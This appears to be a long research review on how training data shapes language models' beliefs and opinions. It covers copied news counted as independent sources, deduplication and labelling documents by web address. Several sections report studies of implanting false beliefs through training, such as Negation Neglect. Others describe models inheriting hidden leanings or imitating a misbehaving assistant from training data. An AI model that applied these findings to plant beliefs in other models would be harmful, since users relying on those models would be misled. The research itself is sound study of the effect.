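A model that reproduced a mixture of 70% Democratic and 30% Republican answers would have an agreement of 0.7. On the questions in the training data, the models exaggerated the majority side by an average of 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. On new questions, the models moved in the same direction but usually less far than the mixture.

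Always choosing the most likely answer exaggerates a majority by itself, but the exaggeration also appeared when the researchers compared full distributions of answers. It persisted when they changed the prompts, added unrelated training data or started from models that were already assistants. It was smallest in copies whose training ended with GRPO. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement followed the training mixture fairly closely.

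Recording only each group's majority answer exaggerates the difference between the groups, even before a model adds to it. Suppose that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans say yes to each question in a set. The method records yes as the Democratic answer and no as the Republican one. In a population that is 70% Democratic and 30% Republican, the real share saying yes is 0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 48%, or 50.8%. In the training data, 70% of the answers are yes, and a model that adds another 12 points answers yes to 82% of the questions.

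Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two parties' answers were distributed similarly on many of the questions. They chose majority answers because these give a reproducible way to tell which group a model is closer to, and they warn that a majority answer does not represent every member. When a question has more than two options, it may not be the answer most members gave. Assigning it to all of them introduces the ecological fallacy into the training data.

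The method also creates group members who match very few real people. If 60% of Democrats gave the most common answer to each of ten questions, and their answers to different questions were unrelated, only 0.6% would give it to all ten, as the "Democrat" in the training data does. That Democrat also disagrees with Republicans on every question, because the researchers removed the questions where the two groups took the same side.

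Training can also pass on an opinion that the text never states. Liu and colleagues had some of their trained models answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, on school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination tested, the smaller models leaned towards the group that their teacher favoured, though no training question asked for an opinion. Reading the training text would not have revealed this leaning. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports a related difficulty in predicting how a dataset will change a model's values. Training on buggy code weakened some safety-related values. A method based on the meaning of the text failed to predict the changes, while one based on the model's internal activity was moderately successful. The researchers describe their overall results as somewhat inconclusive.

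### Quoted, attributed and denied claims

A reader who sees the words "Sam thought: I'll never manage this" learns something about Sam. Wu and colleagues checked what a model learns from it by presenting their training sentences in four ways. The table shows how far each version moved the model's own choices towards the trained belief, in percentage points:

| The sentences appear as | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
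|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own written record of its thoughts | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam preserved 75% to 81% of the effect on the model itself. The written record is in the first person but had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so grammatical person can't explain the difference. The four versions also differ in format, so their ranking may reflect layout as much as whose views they present.

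Training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' answers about Sam slightly more than their answers about themselves, and training on the models' own replies did the reverse, an interaction of 2 to 4 points. But answers about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by nearly as much as the others, so the models largely generalized one person's reactions to themselves and to a stranger.

Denial protects a model even less when it is in the wrong place. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) made up six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They generated documents treating each claim as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the content was false. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on the documents for each claim and asked 50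 questions to test whether the model treated the claim as true.

| Treatment | Answers that treat the claim as true |
|---|---|
| No training | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also give the true facts | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

The same text therefore misled the model far more in training than in a prompt. Repeating the warning before and after every sentence about the claim did not help either. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced belief to 0% for one of the two claims tested this way and 7% for the other.

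In a smaller Qwen model, labels such as "fictional" or "3% likely to be true" had almost no effect, and belief rose above 97% in every version. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, belief also persisted when the documents were attributed to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Training a model on conversations in which an assistant behaves badly could also make the model behave the same way, even with a warning not to imitate the assistant.

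Training rewards a model for predicting every sentence in a document, including false claims surrounded by warnings that they are false. Mayne and colleagues argue that this favours models that represent the claims as true. Training can also produce a model that represents them as false, but further training undoes this.

In the online discussion of the paper, readers objected that models know Harry Potter is fiction, so the usual mix of pretraining text must teach something that these narrow datasets do not. In reply, one commenter recalled an unpublished run in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence itself, and belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. The finding is therefore best established for narrow training on one claim, with few or no other documents contradicting it.

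A source's reputation seems to matter little. *Believe It or Not* (2025) rewrote training documents to attribute a claim to well-known institutions, to plausible invented ones or to no named source, and found little effect on whether models believed it. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat. An informal test of a single false claim by the forum user gabeorosan at first suggested that attributing the claim to a novelist, or having an expert deny it, worked better than a plain warning at preventing belief. The user later conceded that the result came largely from differences in phrasing.

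These experiments used facts, and opinions may behave differently. Accepting a claim labelled false is a mistake, but a model that comes to favour rent caps after reading that Sam favours them has not contradicted the text, even though nothing in the text told it to adopt his view. Ordinary quotations also name the speaker in the same sentence as the view, which resembles the denials that worked. However, "Sam thought" appeared right beside the reaction in Wu and colleagues' data, and the model still showed most of the effect.

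### One opinion in four forms

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same opinion in four forms. In the first, an invented writer, Maria Holt, signs 200 short articles stating that cities should cap rents. In the second, reporters quote Holt saying so in 200 neutral articles. In the third, 200 articles state that most people think cities should cap rents. The fourth uses the same articles as the first, but each is signed with a different name.

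Each copy would then answer three kinds of question: whether cities should cap rents, what Holt thinks about it, and what percentage of the public is in favour. A model that kept the sources apart would give roughly these results:

| Training text | Its own answer | Its answer about Holt | Its estimate of public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt states the view | May move | Yes | Barely moves |
| Reporters quote Holt | Moves little or not at all | Yes | Barely moves |
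| "Most people think" | May move | Moves as for any member of the public | Rises most |
| 200 people state the view | May move | Moves as for any member of the public | Depends on how the 200 were chosen |

The first two rows give a measure of how much a quoted view leaks into the model's own:

leakage = change in own answer after quotation / change in own answer after direct statement

If direct statements raise the chance that the model favours caps from 50% to 80%, and quotations raise it to 59%, the leakage is 9/30, or 0.3. The equivalent figures in Wu and colleagues' experiment are 0.75 to 0.81.

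The earlier experiments suggest several precautions. The test should use questions on which the untrained model is close to evenly divided, unlike the animal-welfare questions. Half the opinions should run in the opposite direction, so that a general tendency to say yes cancels out. Another copy of the model should be trained on neutral articles about the same subjects. The four sets should have the same length and layout and repeat the opinion equally often, and the answers should be worded equally firmly.

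The test would also need many opinions besides rent caps. Wu and colleagues found a difference of about 4 points between the model's own replies and Sam's thoughts. If the difference varied across opinions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the test would need about 110 opinions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of that size.

Three studies have done parts of this. Wu and colleagues compared a model's own statements with a named person's and asked about both, but the statements concerned beliefs about oneself rather than public questions. Mayne and colleagues tested denials of factual claims. Liu and colleagues varied the balance of opinions but did not attribute them to anyone. None of these studies trains a model on views attributed to "most people", compares one author with many while keeping the text the same, or measures how training changes a model's estimate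 of public opinion.

The fourth form has no single correct estimate as it stands. Two hundred people who all want rent caps are strong evidence of public support if they were chosen at random, but no evidence if they were chosen because they want caps. This problem doesn't arise if everybody in the population writes, as in the earlier example of 100 people with one prolific author. In that example, if the training text included every byline, a model that counted people would estimate support at 21%, and one that counted text would estimate it at near 60%.

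## Copied reports counted as separate sources

Suppose a news agency reports that most residents of a town favour closing the high street to cars, and two newspapers print the agency's report as their own. A reader who sees all three reports should be little, if any, more confident in the claim than a reader who sees only one.

Suppose this reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that most residents favour the plan. In odds, that is 1 to 9. Suppose also that such a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 3:

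odds after k independent reports = (1/9) × 3^k

| Reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two independent | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three independent | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| One and two copies of it | 3 to 9 | 25% |

The copies don't change the odds because the newspapers would have printed the agency's report whether or not it was true. If editors do some checking first, a reprint is weak evidence that the report is true. If each newspaper reprints 60% of true reports and 50% of false ones, each reprint multiplies the odds by 1.2, and the original with two such reprints gives a probability of about 32%.

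Reports can also be partly dependent, for example when three reporters interview different residents at the same public meeting. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for this. If the reports' errors are normally distributed with equal spread, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

k reports are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones

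With a correlation of 0.5, three reports provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. Multiplying the odds in the example by 3 to the power 1.5 gives a probability of about 37%, which is closer to the figure for copies than to the figure for independent reports.

A reader who sees only the reports can't know which of these calculations to use. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this for two agreeing reports. They look the same whether the second is a copy or an independent confirmation, but the right probability differs, so no fixed rule applied to the reports alone is correct in both cases. In the example, the right answer is 25% for a copy and 50% for a confirmation, so a compromise of 37.5% would be wrong by 12.5 points either way. To do better, the reader needs information from outside the claim, such as an agency credit or the name of the newspaper's owner.

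### How much news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) looked for copies in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, drawn at random from a large public collection. A program split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if at least about 60% of the runs found in either article appeared in both.

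The program linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy elsewhere. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many matching articles. Of 150 linked pairs that the researchers labelled, 27 were false matches that shared only boilerplate, such as a login page. Deleting lines that recur across the collection removed 24 of the 27, and the overall share remained 18.9%.

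The other 123 pairs were real copies. Of these, 52 were agency stories, 40 were articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were other syndicated material. An AI assistant drafted these labels, but two of the researchers separately checked 100 pairs from a larger set and agreed every time on whether one article depended on the other or on a shared source.

The linked articles form 12,243 chains, or groups of near-copies. If each chain counted as one article, the sample would shrink from 200,000 to about 174,500. Copying therefore inflates the amount of news only moderately on average, but it does so very unevenly. Most chains involve two outlets, but 165 involve between 11 and 50. An opinion in one of those larger chains gets at least eleven times the weight of the same opinion in an article that nobody reprinted.

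### What judges make of three copies

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models count copies as confirmations. They showed four models short reports from invented news outlets about invented people, such as where somebody was born, and asked whether the claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 false claims. The last column gives the results when the models also read a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

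| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since they had no way to tell the two apart. The percentages therefore measure how persuasive the reports were, not how well the models detect lies. The increase from one report to three copies was statistically significant for Llama and phi4 but not for the Gemini models.

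Without the note, a model isn't clearly wrong to be more convinced by three copies than by one. Each report was a single sentence, and three reporters could independently write that somebody was born in Lima in exactly the same words. Bara's proof implies that a model that sees only the sentences can't rule this out. The note ruled it out, so acceptance should have returned to the level for one report. Llama stayed at 74% instead of falling to 6%, and phi4 stayed at 82% instead of falling to 21%.

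Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem. With the note, it accepted none of the claims, true or false, although it had accepted 64% of the false ones after a single report. Much of this contrast may come from forcing the model to choose between true and false. Pro was much more consistent when the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, giving it for 89% of the false claims after one report and for all of them after three copies with the note.

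The forced choice also makes it hard to tell how much three copies changed the other models' confidence. The 80 claims were very similar, so a model whose confidence in each rose from 45% to 55% could switch from rejecting nearly all of them to accepting nearly all. But when "Unsure" was allowed, the share of false claims that phi4 called true still rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies.

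Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlet names. When all three copies carried the same name, it accepted no false claims, while phi4 still accepted 62%. The researchers also tried replacing the note with a table of each report's original source. Acceptance fell to 42% for Llama, 49% for Gemini Flash and 1% for Gemini Pro, but stayed at 88% for phi4.

People make a similar mistake. In a 2019 psychology paper, *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil reported that people failed to distinguish a true consensus among separate sources from a false one based on a single source. Shao and colleagues list this among the human errors that lead developers to tell models to count each source once. Because of this error, developers also can't rely on human raters to notice when copies have persuaded a model, since the copies may have persuaded the raters too.

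### Hiding the copies

If a model ignores a note that some reports are copies, a developer can remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulated stream of news. Each true claim came from one, two or three independent sources, and each false claim came from one source with ten verbatim copies. A judge decided which claims a smaller model should learn. The judge saw either all the reports received so far, up to ten, or only the earliest report from each chain.

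| Judge | True claims accepted: all reports | True claims accepted: one per chain | False claims accepted: all reports | False claims accepted: one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 28% | 24% | 56% | 35% |
| phi4 | 51% | 50% | 57% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 84% | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 67% | 63% | 47% |

Every judge accepted fewer false claims, and acceptance of true claims fell by at most about 4 points on average. Gemini Flash improved least because it usually accepted the first report anyway.

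The gain would have been larger with a better copy detector. The simulated detector missed 8% of copies, a rate the researchers had measured on lightly edited reprints. With ten copies, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%, and a missed copy looks like a second source. For the same reason, the journalist's rule of waiting for two sources let through 57% of the false claims when applied to chains without a judge. It also blocked half of the true claims, because the researchers had given half of them only one source.

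In another test, Metales and colleagues inserted the claims into real articles and ran real detectors on them. Showing only one report from each chain of copies cut the share of false claims accepted from 57% to 9% for phi4 and from 56% to 7% for Llama. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are too favourable, because they had used the same text detector to find the chains. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama. Llama had needed repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones, so hiding copies made it reject more of both.

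### When counting a source once loses evidence

Keeping only the first report works for exact copies, but it loses information when reports share a source and each add something. Shao and colleagues measured the difference using problems with a correct answer. In each problem, two sources gave three reports apiece about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the dependence between a source's reports from 0 (their errors are unrelated) to 1 (they always agree), and gave the models all of these numbers.

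The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source should count as, and how many they counted as for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row, Haiku gave three reports with no independent content almost the weight of three separate ones. A reader who starts from even odds and hears only that source should reach 65%, but Haiku's weight of 2.91 gives 86%. Two older open models did worse, with weights of about 3.4 and 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers.

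Shao and colleagues next told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, which made their answers much worse when the reports were independent. Their mean squared error relative to the correct probability rose from almost nothing to 0.044, a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Haiku also became less accurate when the reports were independent, but it became more accurate when they were copies, because it had been overcounting copies. GPT-6 Luna seldom followed the instruction but still improved slightly with independent reports, because it had been staying too close to its starting probability and the instruction moved it further away.

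Opus and Sol show that a model can discount copies correctly when it is told how reports depend on each other. A newspaper reader doesn't have that information. In an exploratory test, the researchers withheld some of the numbers and described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the original answer in 319 of 998 problems, down from all 998. Some loss was unavoidable because the words did not contain enough information to calculate that answer.

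### How the same words gain weight

The way a program divides text into documents also affects how much the text counts. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave a model four 40-word passages from one document, either as one record or as four, keeping the words and their order the same. The model chose between two prepared answers to a disputed question, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to the answer the passages supported.

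Splitting the document raised that probability by 10 to 33 percentage points across four small models and two datasets. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Both effects kept the same direction when the two versions each had six slots, with identical headings and the same total length, and differed only in how many slots contained text.

A search tool that cuts long pages into pieces may therefore give one page the influence of several sources. If it combines four residents' letters into a digest, it may give them the influence of only one. The models in this experiment had at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger models might be less sensitive to this.

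A statement doesn't even need a source to be persuasive. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six open models multiple-choice questions, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The models abandoned this share of their correct answers:

| Inserted between the two questions | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
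| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same line from six numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The same line from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Six people who agreed persuaded the models less than an unattributed line printed six times, although their agreement should be better evidence. Hu and Qu conclude that researchers who attribute such changes in models' answers to peer pressure are mostly measuring the effect of the answer's text. The models may still have treated the unattributed lines as evidence, as a reader might treat a note in a textbook margin. In a separate test, labelling similar lines as an unrelated random string made them much less effective, though they still changed 52% of the correct answers.

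### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict most clearly on how the number of copies changes a report's influence. Metales and colleagues found that influence rose steeply from one report to three copies for Llama and phi4. Hu and Qu tested two models and found that it fell. One unattributed line changed 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines changed 74.7%. When the lines came from distinct speakers, the share rose from 51.3% with one speaker to 62.7% with six.

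Different starting levels are part of the explanation. A single report from an unknown outlet persuaded Llama only 6% of the time, which left plenty of room for a rise, while the single line in Hu and Qu's test had already changed nine answers in ten. Llama and phi4 were also persuaded less often by ten copies than by three, so both studies show that a long run of identical text can be less persuasive than a short one. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like interference.

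Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a theory that helps explain why the first report can do so much. They compared models' answers before and after another source proposed an answer, in more than ten million trials with twelve models. With two possible answers, their rule becomes

odds after the report = (odds before)^w × strength of the report

A reader who follows probability theory has w = 1. In arithmetic problems, the models had values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs. If w is 0.4 when the model reads the first report about the high street, the starting odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 2.4, and the report raises the probability to 55% instead of 25%.

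Kawada and Kellis also found that pieces of evidence arriving in sequence have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. Models may still treat copies incorrectly. If the same rule with w = 0.4 applied again to each copy, the probability would go from 55% to 77% and then 83%. Each copy would have less effect than the one before, but the final figure would still be far above the correct 25%.

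Another apparent contradiction arises because two studies cited by Liu, Zhou and Wang measured different outcomes. Schuster and colleagues measured which of two conflicting claims a model preferred, and found that repetition made models prefer claims from less credible sources. Ross and colleagues measured whether models' answers were correct, and found that duplicates barely improved accuracy but diverse documents improved it a lot. A duplicate can lead a model to prefer one claim over another without supplying a fact that the model was missing.

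The studies also differ in what information the models were given. Shao and colleagues' best results come from strong models that were told exactly how dependent the statements were. Most of the failures come from smaller models, many of which had to guess whether the statements were independent. It is unknown how Opus or Sol would treat the same agency story under three different bylines if they weren't told that it came from one source.

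### Repetition during training

A model that reads several copies of a report in one prompt can detect that they are identical. But during training, the copies are usually far apart, mixed with other documents, and each one counts in full towards the loss.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested the effect of repeated statements by continuing to train four Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-known facts, written in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. In different runs, they made 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements false, for example by naming Marseille as the capital of France.

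| False share of the training statements | Wrong answer preferred |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

The paper's abstract reports a figure of more than 55% whenever at least 50% of the statements are false, but the detailed results support that figure only when at least 90% are false. At an even split, the models still mostly avoided the false answer, presumably because their original training had favoured the true one. When all the statements were false, the models' answers shifted visibly after only about 100,000 tokens of training, while many models train on trillions.

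Churina and colleagues varied the balance between two claims in the training text and found that each claim's share of the text matters. They did not compare many copies of one report with the same number of independent reports, so their results don't show whether models give copies less weight. There is no obvious reason why standard training would make models do this.

Repetition may matter less when nothing contradicts a claim. In the simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues' smaller model learned 86% of the false claims about invented people when trained on every report and 83% when trained only on the first report of each claim, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the researchers also replayed accepted claims from memory during later training, so the model could still have seen a claim many times after its first report. Political opinions usually are contradicted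 in the training text, so Churina and colleagues' experiment is the closer comparison.

### From facts to opinions

The experiments with invented people and general knowledge test factual claims. Their results apply most directly to reports about opinion, because "most residents favour the plan" is also a factual claim. If a model counts three reprints of that claim as three separate sources, it will overestimate public support for the same reason that it is overconfident about an invented person's birthplace.

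The model's own opinion may be harder to change than its judgments about invented people. The judges accepted almost none of the claims about those people without a report, but they had learned nothing that contradicted the reports. On false claims that contradicted facts it had learned, phi4's acceptance rose only from 7% with no report to 24% with three copies. A model's training text contains a great deal about rent caps, so a few reprints in a prompt may not change its answer much, but that text probably contains nothing about a plan for one high street. Liu, Zhou and Wang came closest to testing opinions because they used disputed questions, and they still found large effects.

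Copies by different people should be counted separately when they express those people's own views. Checking whether a fact is true requires sources that verified it separately, but measuring how many people hold a view only requires counting the people who endorse it, even if they got it from each other. Somebody who signs a neighbour's letter about traffic adds one supporter, but no evidence that the letter is right.

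Suppose a council receives 40 letters against the plan, each in its writer's own words, and its files also contain 300 copies of a letter in favour. The copies could have got there in two ways:

| Origin of the 300 copies | Texts in the files | After removing duplicates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 residents each signed and sent the letter | 300 for, 40 against | 1 for, 40 against | 300 for, 40 against |
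| 300 websites reprinted one resident's letter | 300 for, 40 against | 1 for, 40 against | 1 for, 40 against |

Removing duplicates correctly counts the people behind the reprints but badly undercounts the supporters who signed. Even the correct count of signers shows only that at least 3% of the residents in a town of 10,000 were willing to sign.

### What deduplication fixes

Developers of language models often remove near-identical documents from their training text, a step called deduplication. Metales and colleagues cite 2022 work by Lee and colleagues, who did this so that models would memorise less. Deduplication also limits the influence of an agency story that forty newspapers print word for word. K2-V2's developers instead gave repeated documents more weight.

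Deduplication can't remove copied reports that share little wording with their source. Reporters often rewrite a press release or add a local detail to an agency story. Metales and colleagues collected pairs of articles that seemed to describe the same event but had little wording in common, and two of the researchers labelled the pairs separately. They agreed on 225 pairs, of which 100 were independent reports and 63 came from the same source. Most of the others described different events. A corpus with no duplicates can still contain many reports based on one interview.

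Deduplication also doesn't reduce a prolific author's influence. Upton Sinclair's Lanny Budd novels, for example, are different texts, so they would all be kept. Text shares in a deduplicated corpus would be sure to match population shares only if every person wrote exactly one text, all the texts were the same length, and nobody signed a text written by someone else.

For the council's letters, it would be enough to keep one copy with a list of the people who signed it and a separate list of the websites that reprinted it. Someone estimating support could then count the signatures and ignore the reprints. Most training corpora keep neither list, so once the duplicates are removed, nobody can tell whether the letter had 300 supporters or one.

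## Labelling training documents with their source

Web crawlers record the address of every page they download, so developers already have at least one fact about each document's source. Most discard the address before training. If they kept it, a model could learn to associate each document's text with its source, such as a landlords' association or a tenants' forum.

### An address before each document

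In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) kept the addresses to make training more efficient, not to learn about values. For the first 90% of training, they began each document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", which gives the website's domain name. The model received this line as input, but the loss covered only the document's tokens, so the model was trained to predict what a given site publishes but not which site a document comes from.

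They used documents without addresses for the last 10% of the run, which they call the cooldown, because they had found that a model trained only on labelled documents does badly when nobody supplies a label. Such a model averaged 50.3 on ten tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7 after standard training and 56.7 after labelled training with the cooldown.

These scores come from models with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so adding the addresses cut the data required by a third. Each figure comes from one training run. Each test had 1,000 questions, and that limited number alone leaves an uncertainty of about half a point in an average over ten tests. A one-point gain would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing because Gao and colleagues also found gains with smaller and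 larger models and with three web corpora.

The addresses also gave users a way to steer the model. Given no examples, the model answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly without an address. Putting the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, before each question lowered this to 53.6%, and the address of a trivia site raised it to 60.9%. Even invented addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com improved the average score slightly. Wikipedia's address made the model's random output less toxic, according to an automatic classifier. The model had evidently learned to associate addresses with ways of writing. The same method might produce a landlords' or a tenants' view of rent caps on request, but we can't tell from quiz scores and toxicity.

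In another run, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every page from that site. The average score was again 56.7. The model could not have learned anything from the wording of these labels, so they must have helped by showing which documents came from the same site. Grouping by source was not essential either, since short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave an average of 56.6. The savings in training therefore don't show that information about sources is especially useful.

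### Which labels help

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared several kinds of label by training a model of similar size on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They left 10% of the documents unlabelled throughout training, rather than saving the unlabelled documents for the end. With full web addresses as labels, the model matched standard training after only 60 billion tokens. Quality scores and broad labels for topic and format did not reduce the number of tokens needed.

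Addresses helped only when each test question came with five solved examples. The average score was then 47.8, compared with 46.7 for standard training. Without examples, it was 46.9 compared with 46.7. Fan and colleagues think the model needs a longer prompt to identify the kind of text. That could limit how useful labels are for opinions, because people usually ask chatbots short questions.

They also tried Gao and colleagues' recipe, which ends with a cooldown, and found no improvement over standard training. They suggest that differences in data, models or test software could explain this. Two groups have therefore found that addresses speed up training, but only one of them has found that this particular recipe helps.

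Labels for topic and format were still useful for steering. Choosing a suitable one for each test raised the average score of the model trained on them from 46.7 to 47.5. Fan and colleagues also strengthened the effect of a label by adjusting the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

adjusted logit = logit without label + γ × (logit with label − logit without label)

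With γ = 0 the label has no effect, with γ = 1 it has the effect learned in training, and a larger γ exaggerates that effect. The paper mostly uses 1.5. This may help someone who wants more medical-sounding text, but it would distort an estimate of what a site's writers think. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no about rent caps, and says yes 50% of the time without a label and 60% of the time with the tenants' forum label. The odds of yes with the label are 1.5 to 1. Setting γ to 1.5 raises them to 1.5^1.5, or about 1.84 to 1, so the model says yes 65% of the time and the forum appears more united than the model had learned it was.

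A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the failed labels had been too broad. A quality score with about 25 levels instead of three saved as much training as the address did, and open-ended descriptions of topic and format saved about half as much. The paper also tested the parts of the address separately. The domain name alone gave an average score of 47.2, the part after it, which often summarises the page, gave 46.9, and the full address gave 47.7. Some of the address's benefit therefore probably comes from describing the subject rather than the source.

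### A site is not a person

None of these experiments labelled documents with their authors' names. A personal blog's domain name may identify its author well enough, but Wikipedia's covers everyone who has edited an article, and 4chan's covers all its anonymous posters. A newspaper's domain name covers its reporters, its columnists, the readers whose letters it prints and everyone they quote.

In the earlier example of the mayor whose first priority is order in the streets, the label would show only the newspaper's address. A model could still attribute her priority to the paper, and the label might make this more likely. If forty newspapers printed one agency report, the copies would carry forty different addresses and look more like separate sources than they would without labels. A commentator who writes for six sites would likewise appear under six labels, none of which would show that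 the same person wrote all the articles.

Source labels show how unevenly sites contribute text. In Gao and colleagues' main corpus, the most common 0.2% of sites supplied about 42% of the text, and the top 2% supplied about 65%. A developer could use these figures to limit any one site's share, but they don't show how many people wrote for each site.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tested whether models can tell apart people who write for the same site. They used 2,157 articles by 13 *Guardian* writers and trained classifiers to identify the writer from a model's internal activity, up to 100 tokens into an article. In a middle layer of the network, the classifiers were most accurate for models trained with web addresses or detailed topic labels, and least accurate for the standard model. In later layers, they were always right. Models can therefore distinguish writers from their text alone,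 as Andreas argued, and site labels may help them do so. But a user could not single out one of the 13 writers by giving the *Guardian*'s address, and recognising a columnist's style or usual subjects is easier than identifying what the columnist believes.

### Learning which tag to trust

A label could also affect how much a model relies on the text that follows. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with a small model and artificial labels in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases. The training text included questions and answers about the aliases, such as one stating that "xyz" was a queen.

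Other training documents defined the aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the reliable tag matched the answers, so if one said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" were true of her. Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. One might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers placed "abc" in Britain. A model could therefore predict the answers better by using the definitions with the reliable tag and ignoring the rest.

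In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using each tag for some of them. This stage contained no questions, so nothing rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. They then asked the model about the new aliases and scored its answers as if every definition were true. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, by a small margin that held up over 20 repetitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

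When the tags were uninformative, each marking as many true definitions as false ones, the model stopped distinguishing between them. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much. It absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. A model could therefore believe the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always right.

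When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a third tag that was new to it than on those with the reliable tag. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. The model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable one. The researchers could not explain the result, and when they combined the two stages, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. They also warn that they used only toy data and do not fully understand the cause of the effect.

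Later work uses more realistic text but does not test quite the same thing. Gao and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that their model may have learned to favour documents from useful sites, which would be a similar effect. The experiments on false claims in *Believe It or Not* and *Negation Neglect* are less encouraging, since neither a reputable source nor a "fictional" label made much difference to what models believed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags may have worked because their model had seen many answers that showed which tag to rely on, whereas the models in these two papers had only the wording of the label.

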